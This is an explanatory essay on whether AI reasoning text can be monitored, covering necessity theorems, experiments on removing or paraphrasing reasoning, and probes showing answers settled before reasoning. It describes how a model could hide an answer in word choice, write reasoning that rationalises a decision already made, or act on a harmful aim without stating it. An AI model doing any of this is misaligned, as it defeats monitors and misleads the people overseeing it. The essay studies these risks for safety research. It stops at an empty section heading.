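A model that writes out the right-hand column only has to make one move at a time. The moves F, F, L, L would have ended in B C D E A, so counting the moves of each kind isn't enough. Moves like these can produce 60 arrangements, which correspond to the elements of a mathematical group called A₅. In the full problem, each move is one of the 60 possible rearrangements, chosen at random, and a guess is right one time in 60.

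A dial with 60 marks is easier because only the total of the turns matters, however many the question lists, and a shallow circuit can add them up. The accuracy ceiling for the dial is 100%.

A network can also solve the card problem faster by working out the combined effect of F and L for both pairs of moves at the same time, then joining the two results. Four moves then take two rounds instead of four, and 128 moves take seven. Any network of fixed depth will still run out of layers if the list is long enough, but it can handle a much longer list than if it needed one round per move.

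### What the theorems assume

This faster route puts the card problem in the class NC¹, which allows depth to grow as log n but gives each gate only two inputs. Barrington proved in 1989 that the card problem is among the hardest in the class, so if a shallow circuit could solve it, shallow circuits could solve everything in NC¹. The 1/60 ceiling depends on the conjecture that they can't. This conjecture is standard, but *Ceiling of a Task* listed it as open in September 2026. The paper uses a slightly stronger form, in which shallow circuits fail at every sufficiently large length. Under the usual form, its bounds hold at infinitely many lengths, which still rules out a general solution.

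If someone refuted the conjecture, the ceiling for the card problem would rise to 1 and the problem would no longer serve as an example. The three theorems would still hold, because they relate a model's accuracy to the ceiling, whatever its value.

Another version of the argument requires no conjecture. If a transformer stores each number with a fixed number of bits, AC⁰ circuits, which have no majority gates, can compute a single pass. Håstad proved that these circuits do barely better than chance at telling whether a long string contains an odd number of 1s.

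### Taking the text away

*Ceiling of a Task* reports experiments on small transformers trained from scratch and on open models of up to 32 billion weights. These are accuracies on the card problem, where chance is 0.0167:

| Model | Number of moves | With its text | With the text replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small transformers trained on worked steps | up to 128 | 1.000 | 0.015 to 0.019 |
| Small transformers after reinforcement learning | 32 | 0.709 to 0.804 | 0.014 to 0.019 |
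| Qwen3 32B | 4 | 0.62 | at most 0.030 |
| Qwen3 32B | 8 | 0.29 | at most 0.030 |

The match with 1/60 is weaker evidence than it looks. A shallow circuit can solve the dial problem perfectly, yet small transformers that had learned to solve it in writing also fell to chance without their text, because they had only learned to answer with that text available.

Training networks to answer without text is a better test. With 128 moves, these networks were still perfect on the dial but no better than chance on the cards. On another group, where the ceiling is also 1, they reached only 1/4 because training did not find the circuit that would have solved the rest. A real model can therefore fall far below the ceiling.

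The networks without text could follow many more moves as they got deeper. With two layers they could follow about 8 moves, with four about 30, and with eight about 110, so each doubling of the layers nearly quadrupled the number. These networks learned only this one task and received the correct arrangement after every move during training, so their results don't justify extending the trend to a large language model.

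The theorem can't explain Qwen3's result on four moves, since a four-layer network trained for the task can follow about 30. Qwen3 also scored no higher than 3% on the dial without written reasoning. It hadn't learned to solve these problems without writing out the steps. Models currently need written reasoning for more than the theorem requires, and better training could remove the difference.

### What the model takes from its text

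The ceiling is unknown for ordinary mathematics problems. *Ceiling of a Task* tested three versions of DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 32B on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. Replacing their reasoning with filler lowered accuracy by 0.52 to 0.60, to between 0.13 and 0.33. On AIME, a harder American contest, Qwen3 32B's accuracy fell by 0.82 on one year's problems and 0.69 on another's. Other models trained by reinforcement learning showed the same pattern, even when the reward was random.

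These are large losses, but the theorem limits accuracy only as problems grow, and a benchmark is a fixed list of problems. The theorem therefore can't rule out a future model that solves all of MATH-500 in one pass.

When the researchers cut Qwen3's text short on one year of AIME, accuracy closely followed how often the answer had already appeared:

| Share of text kept | Accuracy | Problems whose answer appears in the kept part |
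|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.133 | 0.158 |
| 50% | 0.333 | 0.383 |
| 75% | 0.600 | 0.683 |

Shuffling the sentences changed accuracy by at most 0.045 for any model on any benchmark. Shuffling the tokens lowered accuracy to what it was with an empty text, although the answer still appeared in 33% to 45% of the shuffled texts. *Ceiling of a Task* explains this drop by arguing that putting the tokens back in order is too much work for one pass. A simpler explanation is that shuffling the tokens breaks up the phrase that marks one number as the answer.

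Either way, the order of the argument matters mainly while the model is writing it. Afterwards, the model only has to find the sentence with the result, so a low score on Basu and Chakraborty's removal test is compatible with the Necessity theorem.

The theorems also don't require the text to be readable or true. A model could number the 60 card arrangements and write only "17, 42, 8, 33". It could also describe every arrangement backwards, as long as it read the descriptions backwards too. In either case, its accuracy would depend on the text just as much as if it had used plain English. Showing that the text is necessary is therefore not enough for Korbak and colleagues' argument, because a monitor can use the text only if the words mean what they appear to mean.

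### Two kinds of difficulty

Jia and Mu studied how reliance on the text changes with difficulty on ordinary questions. They took problems that a model had answered correctly in at least three written steps. They then put an error into one step, deleted everything after it and had the model continue. If the final answer was wrong, they counted the error as having propagated. These are the results for Gemma 2 9B:

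| Questions | Accuracy before any edit | Errors that propagated |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school word problems) | 86.5% | 3.9% |
| MMLU (exams in many subjects) | 74.8% | 22.3% |
| BIG-Bench Hard (varied reasoning puzzles) | 57.9% | 40.9% |

The edits changed numbers or arithmetic signs on GSM8K but changed claims on the other two sets, for instance by inserting a confident statement that a wrong option was correct. To separate the effects of edit type and difficulty, Jia and Mu also tested changed claims on GSM8K and changed numbers on the multi-step arithmetic in BIG-Bench Hard. The changed claims propagated in 6.5% of cases and the changed numbers in 64.5%. Difficulty accounted for 98.8% of the explained variation, and edit type for 0.8%.

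The kind of edit must matter more than that on some tasks, because on the same multi-step arithmetic, changed claims propagated in at most 24.2% of cases, well under half the rate for changed numbers. The overall trend still holds, since it also appears among MMLU subjects that share one format and one set of edits, where propagation ranged from 7.5% in high-school psychology to 53.7% in global facts.

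But the figure for global facts shows that Jia and Mu are measuring something different from *Ceiling of a Task*. They call a question difficult when the model often gets it wrong. Recalling even an obscure fact takes few steps. A model that is unsure of the fact may accept a confident false statement in its text because it lacks better information, not because it needs the text as working memory. School word problems take several steps, yet they had the lowest rate. The study is good evidence that models rely more on their text when they are unsure, but weaker evidence that the number of steps is the reason.

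A low rate of error propagation also doesn't show that the text was unnecessary. In 94.5% of the GSM8K cases, the model continued with correct reasoning without mentioning the error, but it could still write out the remaining steps and may have needed them. Jia and Mu's DeepSeek model, which was trained on the outputs of a model trained to reason, propagated fewer errors overall, apparently because it checks its own work.

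### Easy decisions and easy shortcuts

Many important decisions take very few steps. A model that screens job applicants might reject someone because of a single line in a CV. Deciding to flatter a user, or to pass on a figure the model has reason to think is wrong, doesn't take a long calculation either. A model doesn't need its written reasoning for such tasks, just as Lanham and colleagues' model didn't need it for easy science questions.

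A hard question can also come with an easy shortcut. Suppose a user lists 2,000 card moves and adds that a professor believes the answer is E C D A B. Working out the correct answer takes written steps, but copying the professor's answer takes only one pass. The Necessity theorem limits how often a model can be right without its written reasoning, but not how often it can repeat a suggestion and write reasoning that supports it.

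The same gap exists in the safety argument. An AI agent that wanted to break into a company's network would probably have to write out much of the work, because finding a way in takes many steps that depend on one another, but it might decide to try in a single forward pass. A monitor could then see the agent mapping the network and testing passwords, but no stated reason for doing so. Seeing those steps would often be enough to stop the attack. Monitoring would help less against an agent whose harmful act is small and looks like ordinary work, such as leaving one flaw in a long program.

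### Models that do more without writing

The strength of the argument also depends on how much a model can do in one pass, and this is increasing. Researchers test it by asking models to solve problems without writing out any reasoning. In *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, Ward, Gould and Woodruff measured how long a person would need for the hardest tasks a model can reliably do this way, and found that this time had doubled roughly every year.

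In December 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the institute had expected. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, and did so without writing out any working. The best earlier model tested had managed problems that would take such a student about 6 minutes.

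At one doubling a year, going from 6 minutes to 40 would take almost three years. The two sets of tests may not be comparable. A student's time is also only a rough guide to the number of steps a network needs, since the student may spend some of the 40 minutes on false starts or on remembering a theorem that the model recalls at once. Still, the figures show that some problems that are hard for people need no written reasoning from a model.

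*What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki et al., 2026), a study at OpenAI, identifies lower perplexity as one cause of better reasoning without text. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token in ordinary text. A perplexity of 10 means the model is as uncertain as if it had to choose among ten equally likely tokens. When initial training lowered perplexity, models improved at this kind of reasoning. This makes sense because people often publish a result without the working that led to it, and a model has to do that working in one pass to predict the result.

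Reducing perplexity is also developers' main aim in that first stage of training, so models become more capable without written reasoning as a side effect of ordinary progress. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) gathered evidence for the same link and called on all the leading companies to publish how perplexity relates to this capability in their models.

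Pachocki and colleagues found that some changes in architecture have the same effect. draganover notes that GPT-6 Astra is reportedly a looped transformer, like the Ouro models. With a fixed number of loops, the Necessity theorem still applies, but the circuit is deeper, so the model can handle longer problems before it has to write anything. If the number of loops grew with the problem, hidden states could replace the written reasoning, which is the aim of latent reasoning designs.

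The OpenAI study also covers models' ability to control what they write in their reasoning. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase this ability. Pachocki and colleagues describe both abilities as imperfect measures of how easy a model is to monitor, but they still conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning text as developers make them more capable. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, points out that Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, also helped write Korbak and colleagues' paper, which asked developers to measure and report how easy their models are to monitor.

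In May 2026, AISI staff were already planning for a decline of monitoring that relies on models needing to reason in text. Their report *Loss of Oversight* discusses possible replacements, such as training models to confess to misbehaviour. Many of the experts they consulted thought such training could become a central part of oversight with enough work, though most of the methods are at an early stage. The experts disagreed about whether latent reasoning would replace written reasoning.

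A developer who relies on written reasoning being necessary has to test whether it is for each new model. The simplest test is to have the model do the task in question without any reasoning text. A model that succeeds doesn't need the text, but one that fails may only lack practice at working without it. Qwen3's failure on four card moves shows how far below the theoretical limit an unpractised model can be. The developer would get a better estimate by first training a copy of the model to do the task without reasoning text.

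## Does text that determines the answer mean what it says?

A reasoning bottleneck makes an answer depend on the written reasoning, and so does a task too long for the model to finish in one pass. It is tempting to conclude that the reasoning then explains the answer:

1. The answer depends only on the text.
2. People can read the text.
3. Therefore, people can read why the model gave its answer.

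The conclusion follows only if the answering model uses the words in their ordinary sense. Suppose the relay machine writes "the hint is 0" when the hint is 1 and "the hint is 1" when it is 0, and its answering part gives the opposite of the digit it reads. Its answers are the same as before. The text completely determines them, the question has no further effect, and changing the digit flips the answer, so the machine passes the tests for sufficiency, completeness and necessity. But anyone who takes the text literally will predict the wrong answer every time.

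The second premise can fail too. *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* reports that DeepSeek R1 and two other models often wrote nonsensical phrases and random words before giving a coherent reply. Legibility may depend on the hosting company as well as the model. *R1 CoT illegibility revisited* reports an average illegibility score of 2.30, instead of 4.30, when the R1 test was repeated with a different host. Readers can see when text is illegible, but they can't tell just by reading fluent text whether the model uses it in a way that differs from what it says.

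### What a selection can signal

*Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) raised this problem for classifiers like FRESH, in which one component selects words and another predicts a label from those words alone. The selector could decide the label itself and signal it through the words it keeps. For example, it could keep words from the start of reviews it judges positive and from the end of those it judges negative. The predictor could then ignore what the words mean.

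Jacovi and Goldberg call this a Trojan explanation, because it carries information in a way that its reader doesn't expect. The selector could also use commas for one class and full stops for another. Or it could signal a class by leaving out anything typical of the other classes.

To test whether the selections contained such signals, they trained another network to guess each system's decisions from the pattern of kept and dropped positions, without the words. The table shows the percentage of decisions it guessed correctly.

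| Texts | Chance | Joint training (Lei and colleagues) | FRESH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of single sentences | 50.0 | 59.7 | 52.2 |
| News topics | 25.0 | 41.4 | 35.4 |
| Sentiment of film reviews | 50.0 | 69.1 | 54.2 |
| Findings of medical trials | 33.3 | 33.5 | 38.9 |
| Electronics reviews | 50.0 | 60.8 | 58.4 |

Jacovi and Goldberg acknowledge that the predictor may not use these patterns. Some of the patterns may also come from the reviews themselves, since reviewers may tend to put praise and complaints in different places. FRESH scored closer to chance on four of the five tasks, perhaps because its selector gets no feedback from the final predictor, so training does not push the two to develop a code. The predictor can still learn to use a pattern that arose by accident.

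In another of their examples, the selected word has its ordinary meaning but still misleads. A review reads "Interesting movie about the history of Iran, only disappointed that it's so short." Suppose the selector wrongly judges it negative because "Iran" mostly appeared in negative reviews during training. If the selector has also learned to imitate the words people highlight, it may send "disappointed" to the predictor instead. The predictor then answers "negative", and the error looks like a simple misreading of "disappointed". But changing "Iran" to "Hawaii" would change the answer, even though the predictor never receives either word. The selected text determines the answer without showing why the selector judged the review negative.

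Their remedy is to reverse the order, which they call predict-select-verify:

1. The predictor classifies the full text.
2. The selector chooses words to support that decision.
3. The system checks that the predictor gives the same label from those words alone.

The selection can't lower accuracy, because the decision comes first. A language model could do the equivalent by answering, then writing reasons, and keeping the reasons only if a fresh run reaches the same answer from them. This accurately presents the text as evidence for a decision already made, but it gives up causal faithfulness because the answer doesn't depend on the text.

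Jacovi and Goldberg seem to go too far when they say that the remedy makes Trojan explanations impossible because the selector can't influence the decision. If the predictor has learned to associate commas with praise, a selection of commas could still pass the check.

### Tokens as stored state

In *State over Tokens*, Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025) extend the objection to reasoning text in general. They compare a language model to a person who is solving a problem on a whiteboard but loses all memory of it every ten seconds. In each interval, the person can read the board and add one word. The person would write whatever helped them continue, perhaps in symbols only they understood, and would leave much of their thinking unwritten.

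A model is in a similar position, because it has only the text so far to work from. Levy and colleagues therefore regard reasoning tokens as the stored state of a computation. The tokens hold what the model needs to continue, but they don't have to describe what it has done.

Their example is the Catalan numbers, a sequence that begins 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. To get the next number, a program multiplies the first number so far by the last, the second by the second-last and so on, then adds the products. The sixth number is

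1×14 + 1×5 + 2×2 + 5×1 + 14×1 = 42.

A program that writes down each number and reads them all back needs the first five to compute the sixth. But the list doesn't state the rule, so it only partly explains why the sixth number is 42. Another program could add 10 to every number before writing it and subtract 10 when reading it back. This program would work just as well, but its list would begin 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, and a reader who took the list literally would think the fifth number was 24 when it was 14.

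This proves that a private meaning is possible, but not that language models use one. Levy and colleagues suggest they might not, because models first learn from vast amounts of ordinary writing, and a private scheme might go against that training or require extra computation. Stored state can also explain an answer, as the running totals do in a long addition. Levy and colleagues leave open whether one text can both store state and explain the answer well, since the most useful state for a model may be hard for people to read.

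Some experiments suggest that the meaning of reasoning text matters less than it appears to. In *Beyond Semantics* (2025), researchers swapped the reasoning between training problems, so that it was unrelated to the question. Models trained on these examples performed about as well as those trained on correct reasoning, and often better. *Position* (2025), which argues against calling such tokens thoughts, reports a similar result with incorrect reasoning. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026), adding the same irrelevant tokens to every question improved models' answers, and the most helpful tokens differed between models.

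There is also evidence on the other side. *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?* (Wang, 2026) compared shorter and longer versions of reasoning with the same facts and steps. The longer version still helped more when every number was hidden, and filler of the same length gave none of that benefit.

None of this settles whether the text in a bottleneck means what it says. A model that can read the question can ignore irrelevant reasoning, but in a bottleneck the model sees only the reasoning, so it would have to guess if that reasoning were about some other problem. Hidden states also matter less in a bottleneck. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* found signs that a suggestion in the prompt influenced answers largely through the states at punctuation, spaces and words repeated from the question. Viteri and colleagues' second run would discard those states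 and start from the text, so any hidden message would have to be in the text itself.

### How much room the wording leaves

A small example shows how little room such a message needs. Suppose an exam question has options A to D, each equally likely to be correct. The last sentence of the reasoning can begin with "So", "Thus", "Hence" or "Therefore", and the original model uses each a quarter of the time, whatever the answer. A trained writer could use "So" for A, "Thus" for B, "Hence" for C and "Therefore" for D. A choice among four equally likely wordings carries

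log₂ 4 = 2 bits,

which is exactly enough to identify the answer. An answering part that knew the code could ignore the rest of the text.

Viteri and colleagues penalise a writer for departing from the original model. In this case, the trained writer gives a probability of 1 to a wording that the original model gave ¼, so the Kullback–Leibler divergence is

ln(1 ÷ ¼) = ln 4 ≈ 1.39 nats.

A nat is the unit of information for natural logarithms, and 1.39 nats equal 2 bits. With Viteri and colleagues' weight of 0.1, the penalty is about 0.14. The code also raises the probability of the correct answer from ¼ to 1, which adds 1.39 to the reward, ten times the penalty. They rescale rewards during training, so the ratio would vary in practice, but a code can clearly still increase the total reward under a mild penalty.

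A heavier penalty can also discourage plain statements as much as the code. If the original model would have written "the answer is A", "the answer is B" and so on equally often, a writer that always names the correct option also diverges from it by 1.39 nats. A weight above 1 would therefore remove the incentive to use either the code or the plain statement. The penalty measures how unusual a text is for the original model, not whether the answering part uses its words in their ordinary sense.

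Capping the length of a text still leaves room for hidden information. *Understanding Chain-of-Thought Effectiveness in Code Generation* (2025) gives a general limit of L × log₂ V bits on what a text of L tokens, drawn from a vocabulary of V tokens, can carry about the output. For 50 tokens and a vocabulary of 128,000, that is about 850 bits. Fluent writing allows far less freedom, but even if only one token in ten offers a choice between two equally natural words, 50 tokens can carry 5 bits, enough to pick one answer from 32. A cap can therefore prevent a writer from hiding a long passage, but not the letter of a multiple-choice answer. Concept scores can leak a hint for the same reason.

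Levy and colleagues cite experiments in which trained models embedded information that human readers could not detect. But plain language is the easier starting point for a bottlenecked model, because its answering part begins as an ordinary language model. It can already interpret "the answer is B" but would have to learn that "Thus" means B. This makes a hidden code less likely to develop, though it doesn't rule one out.

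### Giving the text to other models

Viteri and colleagues found that their model's texts also help other models, which couldn't interpret a code private to the first. If a text helps another model as much as it helps the part of the original model that produces the answer, a private code isn't needed to explain the effect. But both models could still use the text in a way that people don't, such as through a learned association between certain phrases and certain answers.

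A model given another model's reasoning may use only the answer stated in it. In *Reasoning that Travels*, Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave weaker models a problem along with a growing share of a stronger model's reasoning. The weaker models solved between 16% and 46% of AIME problems alone, but almost matched the stronger models when they had the complete text. When they had to answer immediately, 94.5% of their first correct answers came only after the text had stated the answer. This shows that they understood the stated answer, but not that they used the argument for it.

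When the weaker models could continue the reasoning themselves, 88.1% of their first correct answers came before the text stated the answer, but they may have been able to solve some of these problems without the text. In *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning*, Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found that as little as 20% of a stronger model's reasoning could let a weaker model solve problems it had previously failed. Partial reasoning from OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B also helped another company's much smaller model, Qwen3 0.6B. This is better evidence that the steps themselves have a meaning that different models share.

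One model's reasoning often helps some models more than others. *CoT-X* (2025) reports that reasoning transfers better between models of the same family. In *Reasoning Relay* (2025), a 70-billion-parameter Llama model scored 60.8%, but accuracy fell to 36.2% when a 1-billion-parameter Gemma model took over after the first quarter of the reasoning. Much of that drop could be because the smaller model is less capable.

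*Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026) compared 84,396 pieces of reasoning from 12 models. More accurate models tended to write reasoning that helped weak models slightly less, with a correlation of −0.39. GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate but ranked 11th for helpfulness. One exception was Kimi-K2-Thinking, which was among the four most accurate models and ranked first for helpfulness. A strong model may skip steps that a weak model needs, so reasoning that helps weak models less is only limited evidence of a private code.

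### Rewording the text before the answer

Another reply is to have a separate model paraphrase the reasoning before the answering part receives it. In the exam example, if the paraphraser replaces the opening word with one of the four at random, the two bits disappear and the answering part has to rely on the rest of the text. But if the paraphraser always changes "So" to "Thus", "Thus" to "Hence" and so on round the list, the two bits survive, and the answering part could learn the new code. The paraphraser also must not see the question, because it could then work out an answer and pass that on. A code based on which facts the text mentions would survive paraphrasing, as it would in Lanham and colleagues' rewording test.

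*Do reasoning models use their scratchpad like we do?* describes a test with an early version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Claude 3.5 Sonnet paraphrased 10,000 of the early version's correct solutions to mathematics problems. One copy of the underlying model then trained on the paraphrases and another on the original solutions, and the two were almost equally accurate. In a related test, a weaker model performed poorly after learning to count from 1 to 3,000 before answering, so extra tokens alone were not enough for good performance.

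The experimenter estimated that hidden codes in the wording accounted for at most about 7 percentage points of accuracy, compared with more than 50 for written reasoning as a whole. The estimate assumes that paraphrasing broke at least a fifth of any code. The result is good evidence that this model's mathematics didn't depend on a fragile code in its wording. It is weaker evidence about other tasks, or about a model trained with a bottleneck, because that training puts more pressure on the model to pack information into its text.

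Paraphrasing can also lower accuracy when there is no code. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) interrupted nine models partway through their reasoning, changed the text in one of seven ways and let them continue. The models usually recovered, even from false statements and random characters, but paraphrasing caused the most consistent drop in accuracy.

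The researchers traced the drop in accuracy to the loss of expressions of doubt, such as "Wait, let me check". These made up 15.3% of sentences in normal reasoning, but only 6.8% in the paraphrased text and 7.6% in what the models wrote next. The models had apparently used those phrases in their ordinary sense, as a prompt to check their work, and the paraphraser had removed them as clutter. A drop in accuracy after paraphrasing therefore doesn't prove that a model is using a code.

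A bottleneck avoids this difficulty because the paraphraser can run after the reasoning is finished. A developer could also keep the paraphraser throughout training, so that the model gains nothing from any code that rewording destroys. That would be a stronger safeguard than the divergence penalty, which applies equally to plain and coded messages.

### Explanations that lead different models to the same answer

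Pal, Bau and Singh (2026), in *Do Explanations Generalize Across Large Reasoning Models?*, tested whether one model's reasoning leads other models to the same conclusion. They used five models and first had a separate model remove any explicit statement of the answer from the reasoning. When the models were given the same reasoning, their agreement rose from 25% to 66% on medical calculations and from 54% to 62% on inferring an instruction from examples.

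The models sometimes agreed on a wrong answer, even when the text didn't mention it. This is more informative than agreement on the right answer, which each model might have worked out from the question. Different models are unlikely to make the same error in a medical calculation by chance, so the shared reasoning must have led them to it. However, removing the stated answer may leave an almost finished calculation, so that a model reading it only has to do the last step.

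Agreement can also increase without accuracy improving. After reinforcement learning on medical calculations, a small DeepSeek model wrote reasoning that led other models to agree 39% of the time, up from 11%, but their average accuracy stayed at about 30%.

Pal and colleagues also asked 15 researchers in computing or healthcare to rate explanations from four systems. Explanations that produced more agreement between models tended to get higher ratings for clarity. But the participants didn't use the explanations to work out answers, partly because many lacked the medical knowledge. Pal and colleagues acknowledge that models may share a bias that people don't have, and treat generalisation as separate from faithfulness.

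The study shows that different models can draw the same conclusion from an explanation, but not that the model that wrote the explanation used it in the same way. The stricter editing test would check this by changing the text to imply a particular different answer and seeing whether the model gives that answer. The relay machine that reverses its digits would fail because it would answer 0 when the edited text implied 1. The model that reads its answer from "Thus" would also fail if the edit changed the argument but not that word.

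## Is the answer decided before the reasoning is written?

Even reasoning text with no hidden meaning can give a false account of how a model reached its answer. Suppose a judge dislikes a defendant's accent and decides to convict. The judge writes three pages about fingerprints and train times and sends them to a clerk, who knows nothing else about the case. The clerk reads them and issues a guilty verdict. If someone rewrote the pages to point to innocence, the clerk would acquit, so the verdict depends on the written reasons. But the judge would have written different reasons for a defendant with a different accent.

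```
case ──> judge's private decision ──> written reasons ──> clerk's verdict
```

A reasoning bottleneck puts the answering part of a model in the clerk's position. The argument against calling the whole system's reasoning faithful has four steps:

1. The question can affect the answer only through the text.
2. The part that writes the text reads the whole question.
3. Nothing in the structure stops that part from settling on an answer first and then writing text that leads to it.
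4. Therefore, the text can cause the answer without stating what settled it.

This argument applies to Viteri and colleagues' bottleneck and to the selector in FRESH. It also applies to Wang and colleagues' CASE mask, because the mask restricts only what the answer tokens can read. The same is true of systems that run code or split the work into smaller calls, because some part of them still has to read the whole question. The argument is weakest for tasks that a model can't solve before it starts writing, though even there the model could settle on a wrong answer in advance.

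The argument shows only that a model could behave like the judge. Whether models do so is an empirical question.

### Predicting the answer before the first word

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, tested five Gemma and Qwen models with up to 9 billion weights on four sets of yes-or-no questions. They recorded the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, before any reasoning. They averaged these states over questions that the model went on to answer "yes", did the same for "no", and took the difference:

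w = μ_yes − μ_no.

They then scored new questions by how closely the hidden state pointed in direction w. The AUC in the table is the chance that a random "yes" question scores higher than a random "no" question, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The last two columns give the share of correct answers that changed when they replaced the reasoning with dots or with an argument for the opposite answer. All figures are averages over the five models.

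| Task | AUC before writing | Accuracy gained from reasoning | Changed by dots | Changed by opposite argument |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting anachronisms | 0.996 | 1.2 points | 7% | 68% |
| Judging social behaviour | 0.996 | −0.2 | 1% | 18% |
| Plausibility of sports sentences | 0.910 | 9.4 | 24% | 36% |
| Putting objects in order | 0.748 | 9.7 | 6% | 32% |

Cox and colleagues conclude that answers are harder to predict in advance on tasks where reasoning helps more. The tasks at the two ends of the table fit this, but the sports questions don't fit well. Reasoning helped almost as much on them as on ordering objects, yet their answers were much easier to predict.

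Prediction alone also doesn't show that the model has decided anything. A sentence about an iPhone at Iwo Jima could produce a hidden state related to impossibility before the model has used that state to choose an answer. Cox and colleagues therefore steered the model by adding a multiple of w to the hidden state at every token it wrote. This changed more answers than adding random vectors of the same length. In one case, the steered model behaved like the judge, writing that Lionel Messi is a basketball player and then using this to justify the wrong answer. In another, it correctly wrote that limes were the cheapest fruit and then rejected the statement that they were.

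The steering results have two weaknesses. In a random sample of 200 wrong answers produced by steering, 108 had both false premises and a conclusion that didn't follow from them, so steering often seems to have damaged the model's reasoning in general. The researchers also steered the tokens of the answer itself, which may have pushed the model towards "yes" or "no" directly rather than through an earlier decision. They leave it to future work to test steering that stops before the answer.

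Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, found early decisions about whether to call a software tool in two models trained to reason at length, Qwen3 4B and GLM-Z1 9B. Probes predicted the decision before the first reasoning token with an AUC above 0.9 on two sets of tasks. This early prediction matched the prediction at the end of the reasoning more than 80% of the time.

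At the strongest setting, steering changed between 11% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model and task. Steering with a vector from an unrelated true-or-false task changed none. In one example, a user asked for the song "Baby Shark", but the only available tool set the volume. Without steering, the model produced an explanation that it couldn't play music. With steering, its reasoning included the same problem but also a justification for using the tool anyway, and it set the volume to 100.

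Esakkiraja and colleagues take this as evidence that the reasoning often rationalises a decision already made. But one of their results suggests that the written reasoning also affects the decision. On one set of tasks, steering Qwen towards a tool call succeeded 62% of the time when the model wrote out its reasoning and only 29% when it didn't. If the reasoning only justified a settled decision, removing it should have made little difference. However, the gap could also arise because a model that writes more tokens receives more steering.

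### Computing the answer while writing

The results differ for arithmetic. In *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026) gave nine models problems such as A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3, A = ?. After three worked examples, a model would restate both equations, work out that B = 5, substitute 5 for B in the first equation and finish with A = 6.

The researchers trained probes to predict the values of A and B from the hidden states at each position. Before the reasoning began, the best probe in Qwen2.5 7B was right 17.9% of the time for A and 50.5% for B, compared with 10% for guessing among ten digits. No model's probe for A exceeded 26% at that stage. Once Qwen2.5 7B was writing, accuracy reached 100% for both values. The probes could reliably predict B around the point where the model wrote B = 5, and A only in the last equation.

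To test causation, Kudo and colleagues replaced hidden states in one run with states from a run on another problem. Replacing states in the reasoning could change the answer to that of the other problem, while replacing states in the question had little effect. The digit the model wrote after "B =" depended on the equation "B = 2 + 3" in its own reasoning, and hardly at all on the same equation in the question. The 50.5% figure shows that a partial result for B already existed before the writing began, but Qwen evidently didn't rely on it, so a probe can find information that the model never uses.

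The study by Kudo and colleagues is narrower than its title suggests. They replaced the model's states while keeping the words fixed, and generated only one token at a time. They explicitly leave out whether the reasoning depends on the model's state before it starts writing, which is when the judge would act. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) is one of the few studies to move states from written reasoning into a run without any. Single states recovered the answer 17% of the time for Llama 3.1 8B and 28% for Qwen2.5 7B. Writing therefore does produce usable results, though most states don't hold enough to give the answer.

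### Task and model

Kudo and colleagues suggest that the two sets of results differ because of the tasks. A model can answer many of Cox and colleagues' questions from memory, and prediction was poorest on the object-ordering task, which is the closest to arithmetic. The kind of answer probably matters too, because a vague signal that something is wrong is enough to predict "no" but not to predict a digit.

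A comparison within single models supports this explanation. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) studied DeepSeek R1 and GPT-OSS-120B on MMLU, which mostly requires recall, and on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. At each point in the reasoning, a probe predicted the final answer from the hidden states, and a second model judged from the text alone whether R1 or GPT-OSS had reached an answer.

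On MMLU, the probe could predict the model's answer from its hidden states almost from the start of the reasoning, long before the answer was clear from the text. On the harder GPQA-Diamond, R1's answer became predictable from its hidden states and its text at nearly the same rate, with an average gap of 0.012 between the two rates, compared with 0.417 on MMLU. For GPT-OSS, the gap fell only from 0.435 on MMLU to 0.227 on GPQA-Diamond, so harder questions don't remove early answers in every model.

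How often reasoning changes a model's answer also depends on how the model was trained. *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics* (Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers before and after reasoning on questions that test common sense, analytical reasoning or graduate-level science. Models trained to imitate the written reasoning of DeepSeek R1 changed their answer in 65% of cases. Ordinary chat models did so in 25% of cases, and models trained to reason by reinforcement learning did so in 24%.

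The same study found something close to the judge and clerk example in real models. The researchers added a professor's supposed opinion to the prompt and looked at cases where the opinion changed the answer but the reasoning didn't mention it. In two of the imitating models, the probability of the professor's answer often rose as the reasoning went on. The reasoning was leading the model to that answer without mentioning the opinion that had shaped the text. Some reasoning models showed the reverse pattern. They mentioned the opinion, but the text of their reasoning barely affected their confidence.

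When Cox and colleagues repeated their tests on GPT-OSS 20B, a reasoning model, they could predict its answers well only for anachronisms, and steering had almost no effect. They suggest that such models determine more of the answer in the text. But Esakkiraja and colleagues succeeded with two other reasoning models, so this isn't true of all reasoning models. Their task was choosing whether to call a tool, which takes little calculation, so the task may again explain the difference better than the type of model does.

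### How training produces early answers

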